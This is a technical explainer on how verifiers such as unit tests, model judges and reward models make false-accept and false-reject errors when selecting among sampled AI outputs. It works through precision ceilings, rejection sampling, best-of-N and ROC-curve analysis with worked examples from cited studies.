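# False accepts and false rejects by verifiers that select among AI outputs: their effects and how to limit them

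## The two errors a verifier can make, and how it selects an output

A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same task vary between runs, and some can be right while others are wrong. Many AI systems therefore generate several answers, check each one automatically, and submit the one that does best on the check. The model that writes the answers is the generator, and each answer is a candidate output. The verifier is the automatic check, which accepts, rejects or scores each candidate. It can't determine with certainty whether a candidate is right, so it makes two kinds of error, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some right ones.

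Suppose a coding model writes 16 programs for one task, and a short test suite selects one to submit. A false accept is a program that passes because no test triggers its bugs. A false reject is a correct program that fails, perhaps because a test expects the wrong result or allows too little time.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives a simple example of a false accept. A task from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One generated program selects the positive numbers but also converts each to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The standard tests contain only integers, so the program passes them. An extended test suite that includes decimals catches the bug.

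Counting such errors requires a better standard of correctness than the verifier itself. Stroebl and colleagues used the extended test suites for this. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) does something similar with LiveCodeBench, another collection of programming problems. It uses the public tests as one of its verifiers and the public and private tests together to decide whether a program is correct. The fuller standard is also imperfect. On another HumanEval task, some programs stop with an error when the input list is empty, while the extended tests require them to return an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues note that the tasks often don't specify what should happen in such cases.

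The present use of learned verifiers dates to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). They trained a model to estimate whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest score. This improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times bigger.

Generating many candidates and keeping one is now a standard way to raise accuracy, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026). *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists products that do this, including Anthropic's Claude 4, which had a "high compute" mode for it, and DeepMind's AlphaCode, which filtered its programs with test cases. Today a candidate is often the whole run of a coding agent, which edits files and executes commands over many steps. Developers also use a verifier's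 output as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this practice.

### Kinds of verifier

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs, compare the results with the expected ones, and return a verdict of pass or fail. Answer checkers for mathematics compare the final answer with a reference and also return a verdict. A crude checker will reject "0.5" where the reference reads "1/2", an example that Gupta and Joshi give. Because answer checkers need a reference answer, they are used mostly in training and evaluation, where the answer is already known.

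A model judge is a language model instructed to assess a candidate and return a verdict or a grade. The judge that Hu and Chong (2026) trained in *SWE-Critix* reads the record of a coding agent's run, writes an analysis and ends with yes or no. Grades carry more information, but a judge that gives a single whole-number grade often gives different candidates the same one. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, report a 27% tie rate on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They get a continuous score instead by averaging all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

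Reward models are designed to return a score. An outcome reward model, trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, gives one score for a whole solution. A process reward model scores each step. To compare whole solutions, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a solution score of about 0.60.

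Some learned verifiers score an output in a single pass through the network, and others write out their reasoning first. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports one comparison in which checking 32 mathematics solutions with written reasoning took nearly 76 times the computation of scoring them in one pass. The two verifiers also differed in size, so the written reasoning does not account for all of the gap.

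Proof checkers such as Lean test whether each step of a formal proof follows by the rules of logic. Stroebl and colleagues treat them as free of false accepts. Gupta and Joshi caution that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind. The false-accept rate is then zero for whether the formal statement is proved, but possibly well above zero for whether the intended problem is solved.

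A verifier that scores answers needs a threshold to decide which to accept, and it accepts every answer that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The ROC curve plots this tradeoff.

### The rates, worked on 1,000 outputs

Six quantities describe a generator and a verifier at work on a task.

- The base accuracy, p, is the probability that one output of the generator is correct.
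- The true-accept rate, t, is the probability that the verifier accepts an output, given that it is correct. Another name for it is recall.
- The false-reject rate, 1 − t, is the probability that the verifier rejects an output, given that it is correct.
- The false-accept rate, f, is the probability that the verifier accepts an output, given that it is wrong.
- Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct.
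- Coverage is the probability that at least one of N sampled outputs is correct. For independent draws it equals 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the coding model writes 1,000 programs for a task on which one in five of its programs is correct (p = 0.2). The test suite accepts 90% of correct programs (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1).

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 20 | 200 |
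| Wrong | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The suite accepts 260 programs, of which 180 are correct. Precision is 180/260, or 69%. In symbols:

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

On a harder task, the same model might write only one correct program in fifty (p = 0.02). If the suite's two rates stay the same, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct programs and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Precision falls to 18/116, about 16%. Most accepted programs worked on the first task, but about five in six are broken on this one, even though the suite distinguishes correct programs from wrong ones as well as before.

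The verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, does not reveal this difference, because it is 90% on both the first task (180 + 720) and the second (18 + 882). Acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, which is 9 here. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, so most accepted programs are correct, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49, so most are wrong. Precision measured on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to precision on hard ones, even in the favourable case where t and f stay the same.

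### Two quantities under one name

In the table, the suite accepted 80 of the 800 wrong programs, so the false-accept rate f, the share of wrong programs that are accepted, is 10%. The same 80 programs make up 31% of the 260 the suite accepted. This second figure, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, is one minus the precision. On the harder task, f stays at 10% but the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises to 84%.

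Researchers use "false-positive rate" for both the share of wrong answers that are accepted (f) and the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Dorner and colleagues and Iyengar use the first definition. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses both. Its formal set-up follows the first, but its table captioned "False-Positive Rates" reports the share of accepted mathematics answers that human experts found to be wrong. That share was 28% for problems where two attempts were enough to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, and 49% where it took five to eight. The share would rise on harder problems even if f stayed constant, because correct answers are scarcer there, so these figures don't establish whether the verifier also became more lenient.

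The ambiguity can make compatible findings look contradictory. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates, and they plot the accuracy of programs that have passed the tests. Iyengar reports that a verifier's false-positive rate rises with the capability of the generator, and presents this as a replication of their result. Both can be true, for example if a stronger model with p = 0.8 writes subtler wrong programs, so that f doubles to 0.2 while t stays at 0.9. From 1,000 programs, the suite now accepts 720 correct and 40 wrong ones. The false-accept rate has risen from 10% to 20%, while the share of accepted programs that are wrong has fallen from 31% to 5%.

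(A third vocabulary comes from logic. Stroebl and colleagues, in their theoretical model, call t "completeness" and 1 − f "soundness". For programs by Llama 3.1 8B and the standard HumanEval tests they put completeness at 1 and soundness at 0.75, hence f = 0.25.)

Hu and Chong publish the full counts for their judge, so readers can calculate every rate. Their test set holds 43,445 runs of a coding agent, of which 28,741 succeeded and 14,704 failed. Before training, the underlying model accepted 85% of the successful runs and 85% of the failed ones. Its precision was 66%, the same as the share of all runs that succeeded, because a verifier with t equal to f adds nothing to the base accuracy. After training, the judge accepted 29,777 runs, of which 24,499 had succeeded. That gives a true-accept rate of 85% and a precision of 82%. The other 5,278 accepted runs had failed. They made up 18% of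 the accepted runs but 36% of all failed runs. If the judge kept these rates on tasks where only one run in five succeeds, its precision would be about 37%.

### Three selection rules

How these rates affect the submitted answer depends on the rule for choosing an output from the verdicts or scores. The figures below assume that draws are independent and that t and f are the same for every draw.

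The simplest rule is to submit any accepted output. The system draws all 16 programs, runs the suite on each and submits one that passes, chosen at random. If none passes, it submits nothing, which Iyengar counts as a failure. With p = 0.2 the suite accepts 26% of programs, so the chance that at least one of the 16 passes is 99%, and the submitted program is correct about 69% of the time. Coverage for the same 16 draws is 97%. The verifier's errors cause this gap, and nearly all of it is due to false accepts. Further draws would barely narrow it because the success rate under this rule can't exceed the verifier's precision. On the harder task coverage is 28%, and the system submits a correct program about 13% of the time.

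In rejection sampling, the system draws programs one at a time, runs the suite on each, and submits the first one that passes. Dorner and colleagues show that the accuracy of the result is exactly the precision of the verifier. The average number of draws is one divided by the probability that the suite accepts a program. For p = 0.2 that is 1/0.26, or just under 4, compared with 5 for a perfect verifier. On the harder task, the imperfect suite stops after about 9 draws on average, compared with 50 for a perfect one. Quick success under rejection sampling may therefore be the result of false accepts. False rejects have the opposite effect, since they discard good programs and so increase the number of draws.

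In best-of-N, the system draws N outputs, scores them all and submits the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Lightman and colleagues used this rule to compare reward models, because a more reliable model gives the top score to a correct solution more often. If the verifier returns only pass or fail, all passing programs tie for first place, and best-of-N works like the first rule, except that it submits a random failing program when nothing passes.

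When the verifier gives each program a real-valued score, there is no threshold, so no single pair of t and f describes how it selects. Among 16 programs at p = 0.2, on average about 3 are correct and 13 are wrong, and the system fails whenever any wrong program outscores all the correct ones. It can therefore fail because of one wrong program that the verifier scores too high, even if the verifier scores most of the others very low. A low score for a correct program does no harm as long as another correct program scores highest.

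## Proofs about verifiers that only accept or reject

When a verifier only accepts or rejects, the chance of submitting a correct answer has an exact formula. Iyengar proves it for a system that draws N outputs and submits one of the accepted ones at random. On a single draw, the probability that the output is correct and the verifier accepts it is a = tp. The probability that the verifier accepts the output at all is s = tp + f(1 − p), because it also accepts some wrong outputs. After N draws,

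success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

To see why, suppose the system checks its N outputs in random order and submits the first that passes. Each accepted output is equally likely to come first, so this is the same as choosing among them at random. The system submits a correct output at check k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 outputs, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1), and then accepts a correct one, which has probability a. Summing a(1 − s)^(k − 1) over k from 1 to N gives the formula. Rejection sampling with a limit of N draws therefore has the same success rate as drawing all N and picking any accepted output, and its only advantage is that it can stop before drawing all N.

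The term 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that at least one output passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a/s is the verifier's precision, which doesn't depend on N. Iyengar calls this ratio the precision ceiling. As before, submitting nothing counts as a failure.

For the coding model with p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a is 0.18, s is 0.26 and the ceiling is 0.69.

| Draws (N) | Chance that something passes | Success | Coverage |
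|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |

With one draw, the system succeeds less often than it would with no verifier (0.18 against 0.20), because the verifier has no other answer to choose and sometimes rejects a correct one. Iyengar finds this loss with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Filtering single attempts through a model judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Success at N = 1 is tp, so the judge must have rejected about 23% of the correct patches. In the worked example, a second draw raises success to 0.31, above the 0.20 achieved by a single draw with no verifier.

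The loss at N = 1 also depends on what the system does when no output passes. *Networks of Networks* (Davis, Hanin and colleagues, 2024) derives an earlier form of the formula for a system that then returns a random answer. If the system picks one of the rejected outputs, success rises by (1 − s)^N × p(1 − t)/(1 − s), which is the chance that all N outputs are rejected times the share of rejected outputs that are correct. This restores success to p at N = 1 but adds only 0.0002 at N = 16. The paper also proves that, with unlimited draws and p strictly between 0 and 1, the system beats a single draw if and only if t is greater than f.

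They tried the system on a factoring task. GPT-4o found the factors of a product of two three-digit primes 3.7% of the time, and as a verifier it had t = 0.97 and f = 0.1. They report 36.6% success over 10,000 examples with ten draws per problem, and say this agrees with the theory. But the formula gives about 21% for those rates. Ten independent draws would contain a correct answer only 31% of the time, so even a perfect verifier couldn't have reached 36.6%. Either the rates differed between the measurements or the draws were not independent. Either way, the experiment doesn't confirm the formula.

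How soon the ceiling matters depends on f. Iyengar shows that success is at most N × f lower than it would be with a verifier that has the same t but no false accepts. With f = 0.001 and ten draws, false accepts lower success by at most one percentage point. If t and f are both at least 0.1 on every task, success is within 1% of its ceiling after 44 draws.

### Which error lowers the ceiling

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that false accepts do more harm than false rejects, and they train process reward models accordingly. They base their argument on a theorem about best-of-N with a pass-or-fail verifier. If the verifier accepts some wrong outputs but never rejects a correct one, accuracy approaches p/(p + (1 − p)f) as N grows, where p is the probability that an output is correct and f is the probability that the verifier accepts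 a wrong one. This limit is below 1 and falls as f rises. If the verifier rejects some correct outputs but never accepts a wrong one, accuracy approaches 1. They conclude that false accepts lower the accuracy that best-of-N can reach, while false rejects only increase the N needed to get close to it.

Both results follow from the success formula. When f = 0, the ceiling is 1 and success is 1 − (1 − tp)^N. At p = 0.2, reaching 95% takes 16 draws if t = 0.9 and 32 draws if t = 0.45, so false rejects only increase the number of draws needed.

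However, each half of the theorem sets the other error to zero, and most real verifiers make both. Since acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by t/f, the ceiling is then given by

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × t/f

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives this relation from Bayes' rule and builds a theory of verification on it. The ceiling depends on t and f only through their ratio, so false rejects lower it whenever f is above zero. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, cutting t from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 0.69 to 0.56.

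Reducing either error raises the ceiling, so both help, but reducing false accepts generally still helps more. Halving f from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the odds and raises the ceiling from 0.69 to 0.82. Eliminating false rejects, by raising t from 0.9 to 1, raises it only to 0.71. A verifier that already accepts 90% of correct outputs can gain little from a higher t, which can't exceed 1, whereas f can keep falling towards zero. For small changes, lowering f by one percentage point raises the ceiling t/f times as much as raising t by one point, which is nine times as much here. This advantage shrinks when t is low. For a verifier with t = 0.3 and f = 0.1, doubling t raises the ceiling as much as halving f, and it also reduces the number of draws.

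So a stricter verifier isn't always better, even with unlimited draws. Strictness usually lowers both t and f, and the ceiling rises only if f falls by a larger proportion. Agrawal and colleagues list results for several models on PRMBench, a benchmark of single reasoning steps. GPT-4o accepted 83% of the correct steps and 42% of the wrong ones. GenPRM-7B, a process reward model, was stricter, accepting 52% and 26%. Both accepted correct steps about twice as often as wrong ones. If they judged whole outputs at these rates, with p = 0.2, both would have a ceiling of about 0.33, but the stricter one would need about three draws per acceptance instead of two.

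The claim that false rejects only slow the system down also requires t to be above zero on every task. If a unit test checks for the wrong result, every correct program fails it, and drawing more programs doesn't help. Stroebl and colleagues mention that a verifier could reject every correct solution to a task, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. If it happened on 5% of tasks, average success could not exceed 95% even with no false accepts.

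The asymmetry arises because the system can recover from one kind of error but not the other. In resampling, an acceptance ends the process, while a rejection leads to another draw. Some kinds of search can instead recover from a false accept but not from a false reject. In backtracking search, a program builds a solution one decision at a time and goes back when it gets stuck. A verifier can speed this up by judging whether a partial solution can still succeed. If it rejects a good partial solution, the search permanently abandons that branch. If it accepts one that can't succeed, the search only loses time before it runs into a contradiction.

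Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, measured the difference on logic puzzles with 50 true-or-false variables. They gave the search a perfect verifier and then corrupted its verdicts. When they turned 20% of the correct verdicts to continue into rejections, the share of puzzles solved fell from 100% to 56%, and at 50% the search solved none. When they corrupted the verdicts to go back, even at a rate of 50%, it still solved every puzzle. (They call a wrong rejection a "false positive", because their verifier's positive verdict is the decision to go back.)

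Their proof shows why wrong rejections are so damaging. If the path to a solution passes M checks, and the verifier wrongly rejects at each with probability r, the path survives with probability (1 − r)^M. With 20 checks, a rate of 3.4% is enough to lose half of such paths. The measured solve rates are higher than this because a puzzle can have several paths to a solution. The result assumes that the solver can recognise a true solution with certainty. Agrawal and colleagues are interested in search through written reasoning, where there may be no such final check and an early false accept can carry through to the submitted answer.

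### Tasks of different difficulty

The formula applies to one task at a time. Across tasks of different difficulty, an answer that passes on a late attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, half easy, with p = 0.8, and half hard, with p = 0.02. The verifier has t = 1 and f = 0.1 on all of them, and the system keeps trying each task until an answer passes.

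| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 410 | 59 | 13% |
| 2 | 531 | 81 | 45 | 36% |
| 3 | 405 | 21 | 38 | 65% |
| 4 | 346 | 9 | 34 | 79% |
| 5 | 303 | 6 | 30 | 82% |

The mix of tasks changes between the first attempt and the fifth, while the verifier stays just as strict and the generator just as good. The first attempt settles most of the easy tasks, so nearly all the tasks still open by the fifth are hard, and 83% of accepted answers on hard tasks are wrong.

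Rao and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a shortcut. If the verifier first accepts an answer on attempt N, they treat the task's acceptance rate as 1/N. For a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is then f(N − 1)/(1 − f). When f = 0.1, this share is 11% at N = 2 and 44% at N = 5. The shortcut fails once N exceeds 1/f, because no task can have an acceptance rate below f.

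Averaging p over tasks before applying the formula overstates the ceiling. In the example, the average p is 0.41, which gives a ceiling of 87%. The true ceiling is 57%, the average of the ceilings for easy tasks (98%) and hard tasks (17%). (The 87% is the share of accepted first attempts that are correct, but fewer than half of the tasks have an accepted answer after one attempt.) Averaging also inflates estimates of coverage. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

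Variation in f has the opposite effect. With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on every task, the ceiling is 0.69. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong answer on one task in ten and none on the others, the average f is still 0.1, but the average ceiling rises to 0.92 because false accepts affect only a tenth of the tasks. Real test suites seem to be closer to the second case. On CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, Iyengar finds that f for the public tests is zero on most tasks and high on a few. Stroebl and colleagues likewise attribute much of the gap between weak and strong models to a subset of tasks with poor tests. A ceiling calculated from the average p and average f can therefore be too high or too low.

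### When a wrong answer has a cost

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice a program with a hidden bug may do more harm than no program. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and submitting nothing is worth 0. If the accepted answer is correct with probability q, submitting it is worth q − c(1 − q) on average. This is positive only if

q > c/(1 + c)

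If accepting a bug does as much harm as accepting a working program does good, precision has to exceed 50%. If it does four times as much harm, precision has to exceed 80%. Aksu obtains an equivalent threshold from Chow's rule, a classical result on when a classifier should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to grading language models. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and deducting 3 points for a mistake when a correct answer earns 1, so that the penalty matches the threshold (3/(3 + 1) = 0.75).

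In terms of the verifier's rates, the rule is that submitting is worthwhile if p/(1 − p) × t/f is greater than c. If t/f = 9, c must be below 2.25 for a task with p = 0.2 and below 0.18 for one with p = 0.02.

If all tasks have the same p and draws carry no penalty, the best number of draws is either unlimited or zero. Every acceptance has the same precision, so if the first is worth submitting, so are the rest. The best number can fall between these extremes when tasks differ and the system can't identify the hard ones. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a penalty of 1 for a wrong submission requires a precision above 50%. Acceptances on the second attempt are 64% correct and those on the third only 35%, so the system should stop after two attempts. At a penalty of 4, it should stop after one. At a penalty of 8, it should make no attempts, because the required precision is 89% and even first-attempt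 acceptances are only 87% correct. It should keep trying indefinitely only if the penalty is below about 0.2. A system that could identify the hard tasks would do better. At a penalty of 4, it would skip them and keep trying the easy ones until something passed.

Stroebl and colleagues work out a model of this kind with rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They class 58% of tasks as easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% as hard, with p = 0.13, and set t = 1 and f = 0.25. Each rejection raises the estimated probability that the task is hard. The best number of attempts is three when the penalty for a false accept is 0.7, two when it is 1, and one when it is 2. When the penalty is 10, the best number is zero for this generator and for almost all the others they consider. These results ignore the computation each attempt uses, and counting it could only reduce the best number of attempts.

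Penalizing wrong answers also changes the comparison at N = 1. Submitting nothing is now sometimes the right choice, and falling back on a random rejected output is rarely worthwhile. In the coding example, under 3% of rejected programs are correct, so the fallback helps only if the penalty for a bug is less than about 0.03.

### Where independence fails

The proof of the success formula assumes that draws are independent for a given task, so knowing that one output is correct, or that the verifier accepted it, gives no information about the others. Differences between tasks don't violate this assumption, because one can apply the formula to each task with its own values of p, t and f, then average the results.

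Near-duplicate outputs do violate it. Suppose the 16 programs in the coding example are four distinct programs, each written four times. The tests give all copies of a program the same verdict, so 16 draws give the same chance of success as four, which is 0.48 instead of 0.69. Iyengar notes that the formula does not account for such repetition and so may be biased, especially at large N.

Drawing from two different generators gives more variety, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems. Iyengar calculates that mixing them would add about 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. A second generator helps only if it does better on the tasks that the first still fails.

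Verifiers can also miss the same errors. Suppose a program must pass two test suites, each with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and their errors are independent for correct programs and for wrong ones. Passing each suite then multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 9. At p = 0.2, precision reaches 95%, although the pair accepts only 81% of correct programs. But if the second suite tests the same inputs as the first, it accepts the same programs, and precision stays at 69%, the same as with one suite. Aksu proves more generally that no chain of verifiers that all use the same evidence can be more reliable than the best possible decision from that evidence.

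Asking a model judge several times and taking the majority verdict can lower the ceiling. Iyengar proves that this happens exactly when the repeated calls increase f by a larger factor than they increase t. In his example, the judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the other 10%. On each call, it has a 75% chance of accepting a wrong answer from one group, which makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting one from the remaining 40%. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. With a large number of calls, the majority verdict accepts the first group and rejects the second, so f rises to 60% while t stays at 90%. At p = 0.4, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If the judge instead accepts each correct answer on 60% of calls, the majority verdict raises t from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the same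 increase in f.

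## Proofs about verifiers that give a score

A model judge or reward model that scores answers has a different pair of error rates for every threshold, and the ROC curve is the set of all these pairs. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is above every score and the verifier accepts nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve rises to (1, 1), where the verifier accepts everything.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a given task, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on the base accuracy p and the shape of this curve. They write the curve as a function T(f), the highest true-accept rate that any threshold achieves with a false-accept rate of at most f. Each curve describes one verifier judging one generator on one task.

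The slope of the curve at a given threshold shows how informative that score is. Lowering the threshold slightly admits a new group of answers with nearly the same score. Where the slope is 4, this group contains 4% of all correct answers for every 1% of all wrong ones, so being in the group multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4. The slope plays the same role as the ratio t/f for a pass-or-fail verifier, but it describes only the answers at the threshold rather than all accepted answers.

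One simple curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8) and then straight to (1, 1). Its slope is 4 on the lower segment and 0.25 on the upper one, so the scores sort answers into a better and a worse group but don't help tell answers apart within either group. A pass-or-fail verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 has this curve if it breaks ties at random, so the results of the previous section are a special case of the results below.

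### Accuracy and cost at each threshold

As before, the accuracy of rejection sampling is the verifier's precision, and the average number of draws is one divided by the share of answers that the verifier accepts. Both now vary with the threshold, which sets the operating point (f, T(f)):

average number of draws = 1 / (pT(f) + (1 − p)f)

accuracy = pT(f) / (pT(f) + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.2, the example curve gives these values as the threshold rises.

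| False-accept rate f | True-accept rate T(f) | Average draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 31 | 50% |

Accuracy rises by 14 percentage points for each extra draw until it levels off at 50%, at about 3.1 draws. Any stricter threshold discards the same fraction of correct and wrong answers, so even drawing ten times as many answers would not raise accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that, in general, each straight segment of the ROC curve produces a straight segment in the graph of accuracy against the average number of draws, and a segment that lies on a line through the origin produces a flat one.

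### Best-of-N as an integral

Best-of-N has no threshold, so its accuracy depends on the whole curve. The formula is

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(f)^(N − 1) df, integrated from f = 0 to f = 1

where ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − T(f)).

The part after the minus sign is the probability that a wrong answer wins. Each of the N draws is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a wrong draw, let f be the share of wrong answers that would outscore it. This share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the formula integrates over f. The wrong draw wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower. Each of them does so with probability ψ(f), which adds the probability that it is wrong and scores lower, (1 − p)(1 − f), to the probability that it is correct and scores lower, p(1 − T(f)). The formula multiplies by N because any of the N draws could win. For a perfect verifier, T(f) is 1 everywhere,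 and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the example curve, the integral gives an accuracy of 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.68^(N − 1), where 0.68 is the probability that a single draw falls in the worse group. As N grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one draw falls in the better group, where half of the answers are correct. Accuracy is 30% at N = 2, 41% at N = 4 and 48% at N = 8, and approaches the same 50% that rejection sampling reached.

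### The limit that both methods share

The two methods have the same limit on every curve that starts at (0, 0) and is smooth near that point. For rejection sampling, divide the top and bottom of the accuracy formula by f:

accuracy = p × T(f)/f / (p × T(f)/f + 1 − p)

As the threshold rises, f approaches zero and T(f)/f approaches T'(0), the slope of the curve at the origin. The limit is therefore

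T'(0)p / (T'(0)p + 1 − p)

For best-of-N, ψ(f) is highest at f = 0, so when it is raised to a large power, only the region near zero contributes much to the integral. There, ψ(f) is approximately 1 − kf, where k = T'(0)p + 1 − p. The integral of (1 − kf)^(N − 1) is then about 1/(Nk), so a wrong answer wins with probability (1 − p)/k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the same limit. In the example, T'(0) = 4 and p = 0.2, so the limit is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8), or 50%.

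If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin, at T(0) > 0, and both methods reach 100% accuracy. Rejection sampling does so with a finite number of draws on average, since its threshold can be just above the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. If 5% of correct answers clear that threshold and p = 0.2, it takes 100 draws on average.

Iyengar derives the limit for top-score selection directly from the distribution of scores, assuming that answers to a task are independent. If the verifier uses a limited number of grades, such as 0 to 10, accuracy approaches the fraction of correct answers among those with the highest grade that occurs. Suppose a judge gives a 10 to 30% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. With p = 0.2, about 71% of the answers graded 10 are correct, and best-of-N accuracy approaches this figure as N grows, however well the judge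 uses the grades from 0 to 9. A finer scale would help only if it separated correct from wrong answers among those that now receive a 10.

For continuous scores, accuracy tends to the precision among the highest-scoring answers, provided that this precision settles to a fixed value as the score rises. This is the same limit as before, because the slope of the ROC curve at the origin determines the odds that a top-scoring answer is correct. Iyengar contrasts it with the ceiling for a verifier that only accepts or rejects, which is the average precision over all accepted answers. Precision at the top of the range may be higher or lower than that average, so it has to be measured.

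### Small budgets, large budgets and the area under the curve

Because the limit depends only on the bottom-left corner of the curve, two verifiers can have the same limiting accuracy even if their curves differ everywhere else. At small budgets, the top-right corner matters instead. A rejection sampler limited to slightly more than one draw per task must accept nearly every answer, so it can improve accuracy only by rejecting the few with the lowest scores. If the curve is flat near the top-right corner, those rejected answers are all wrong.

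Two more curves, each made of two straight segments, show the contrast. The flat-topped curve rises from the origin to (0.4, 1) and then stays level. With this curve, the lowest scores all belong to wrong answers, but the highest scores are only moderately reliable. The steep curve rises from the origin to (0.05, 0.65) and then more slowly to (1, 1). Here the highest scores are very reliable, but about a third of correct answers get low scores. The table compares both curves with the earlier example at p = 0.2.

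| Curve | Slope at origin | Rejection sampling, 2 draws on average | Rejection sampling, 4 draws | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-topped, via (0.4, 1) | 2.5 | 38% | 38% | 30% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| Example, via (0.2, 0.8) | 4 | 34% | 50% | 30% | 41% | 50% | 50% |
| Steep, via (0.05, 0.65) | 13 | 32% | 55% | 30% | 44% | 73% | 76% |

Rejection sampling does best with the flat-topped curve when it averages two draws, and with the steep curve when it averages four. At four draws, performance with the flat-topped curve has already reached its limit. A developer who compared these verifiers at two draws would choose the one with the lowest limit.

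All three curves have the same area beneath them, 0.8. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is a common measure of a verifier's quality, and *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) lists it among its standard metrics, although its primary measure for selection is best-of-N accuracy. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. This is exactly what best-of-2 needs. The system succeeds if both answers are correct, or if one is correct and outscores the other, so

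accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC

That is why the three curves tie at N = 2. For larger N, AUC is a weak guide to accuracy. If a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, an AUC of A guarantees that the ROC curve's slope at the origin is at least 1/(2(1 − A)), but it sets no upper bound on the slope. At p = 0.2, an AUC of 0.8 therefore allows the limit of accuracy as N grows to be anywhere from 38% to 100%. An AUC of 0.99 guarantees a limit of at least 93% at p = 0.2, but only about 50% on a hard task with p = 0.02.

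Pooling answers from different tasks can also inflate AUC. For a verifier of software patches on SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar finds an AUC of 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 within tasks. The verifier tends to give higher scores on issues that the agent solves more often, so the pooled figure partly measures how well it tells easy issues from hard ones. That ability doesn't help selection, which only compares answers to the same issue. For systems that draw many answers, a better measure would cover only the bottom-left part of the curve within each task, and some training losses target that part.

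### When rejection sampling beats best-of-N

In every row of the table, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same number of draws. Dorner and colleagues prove that this always holds when the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. The curve is concave exactly when a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. Their abstract states the advantage without this condition, but the proposition requires it.

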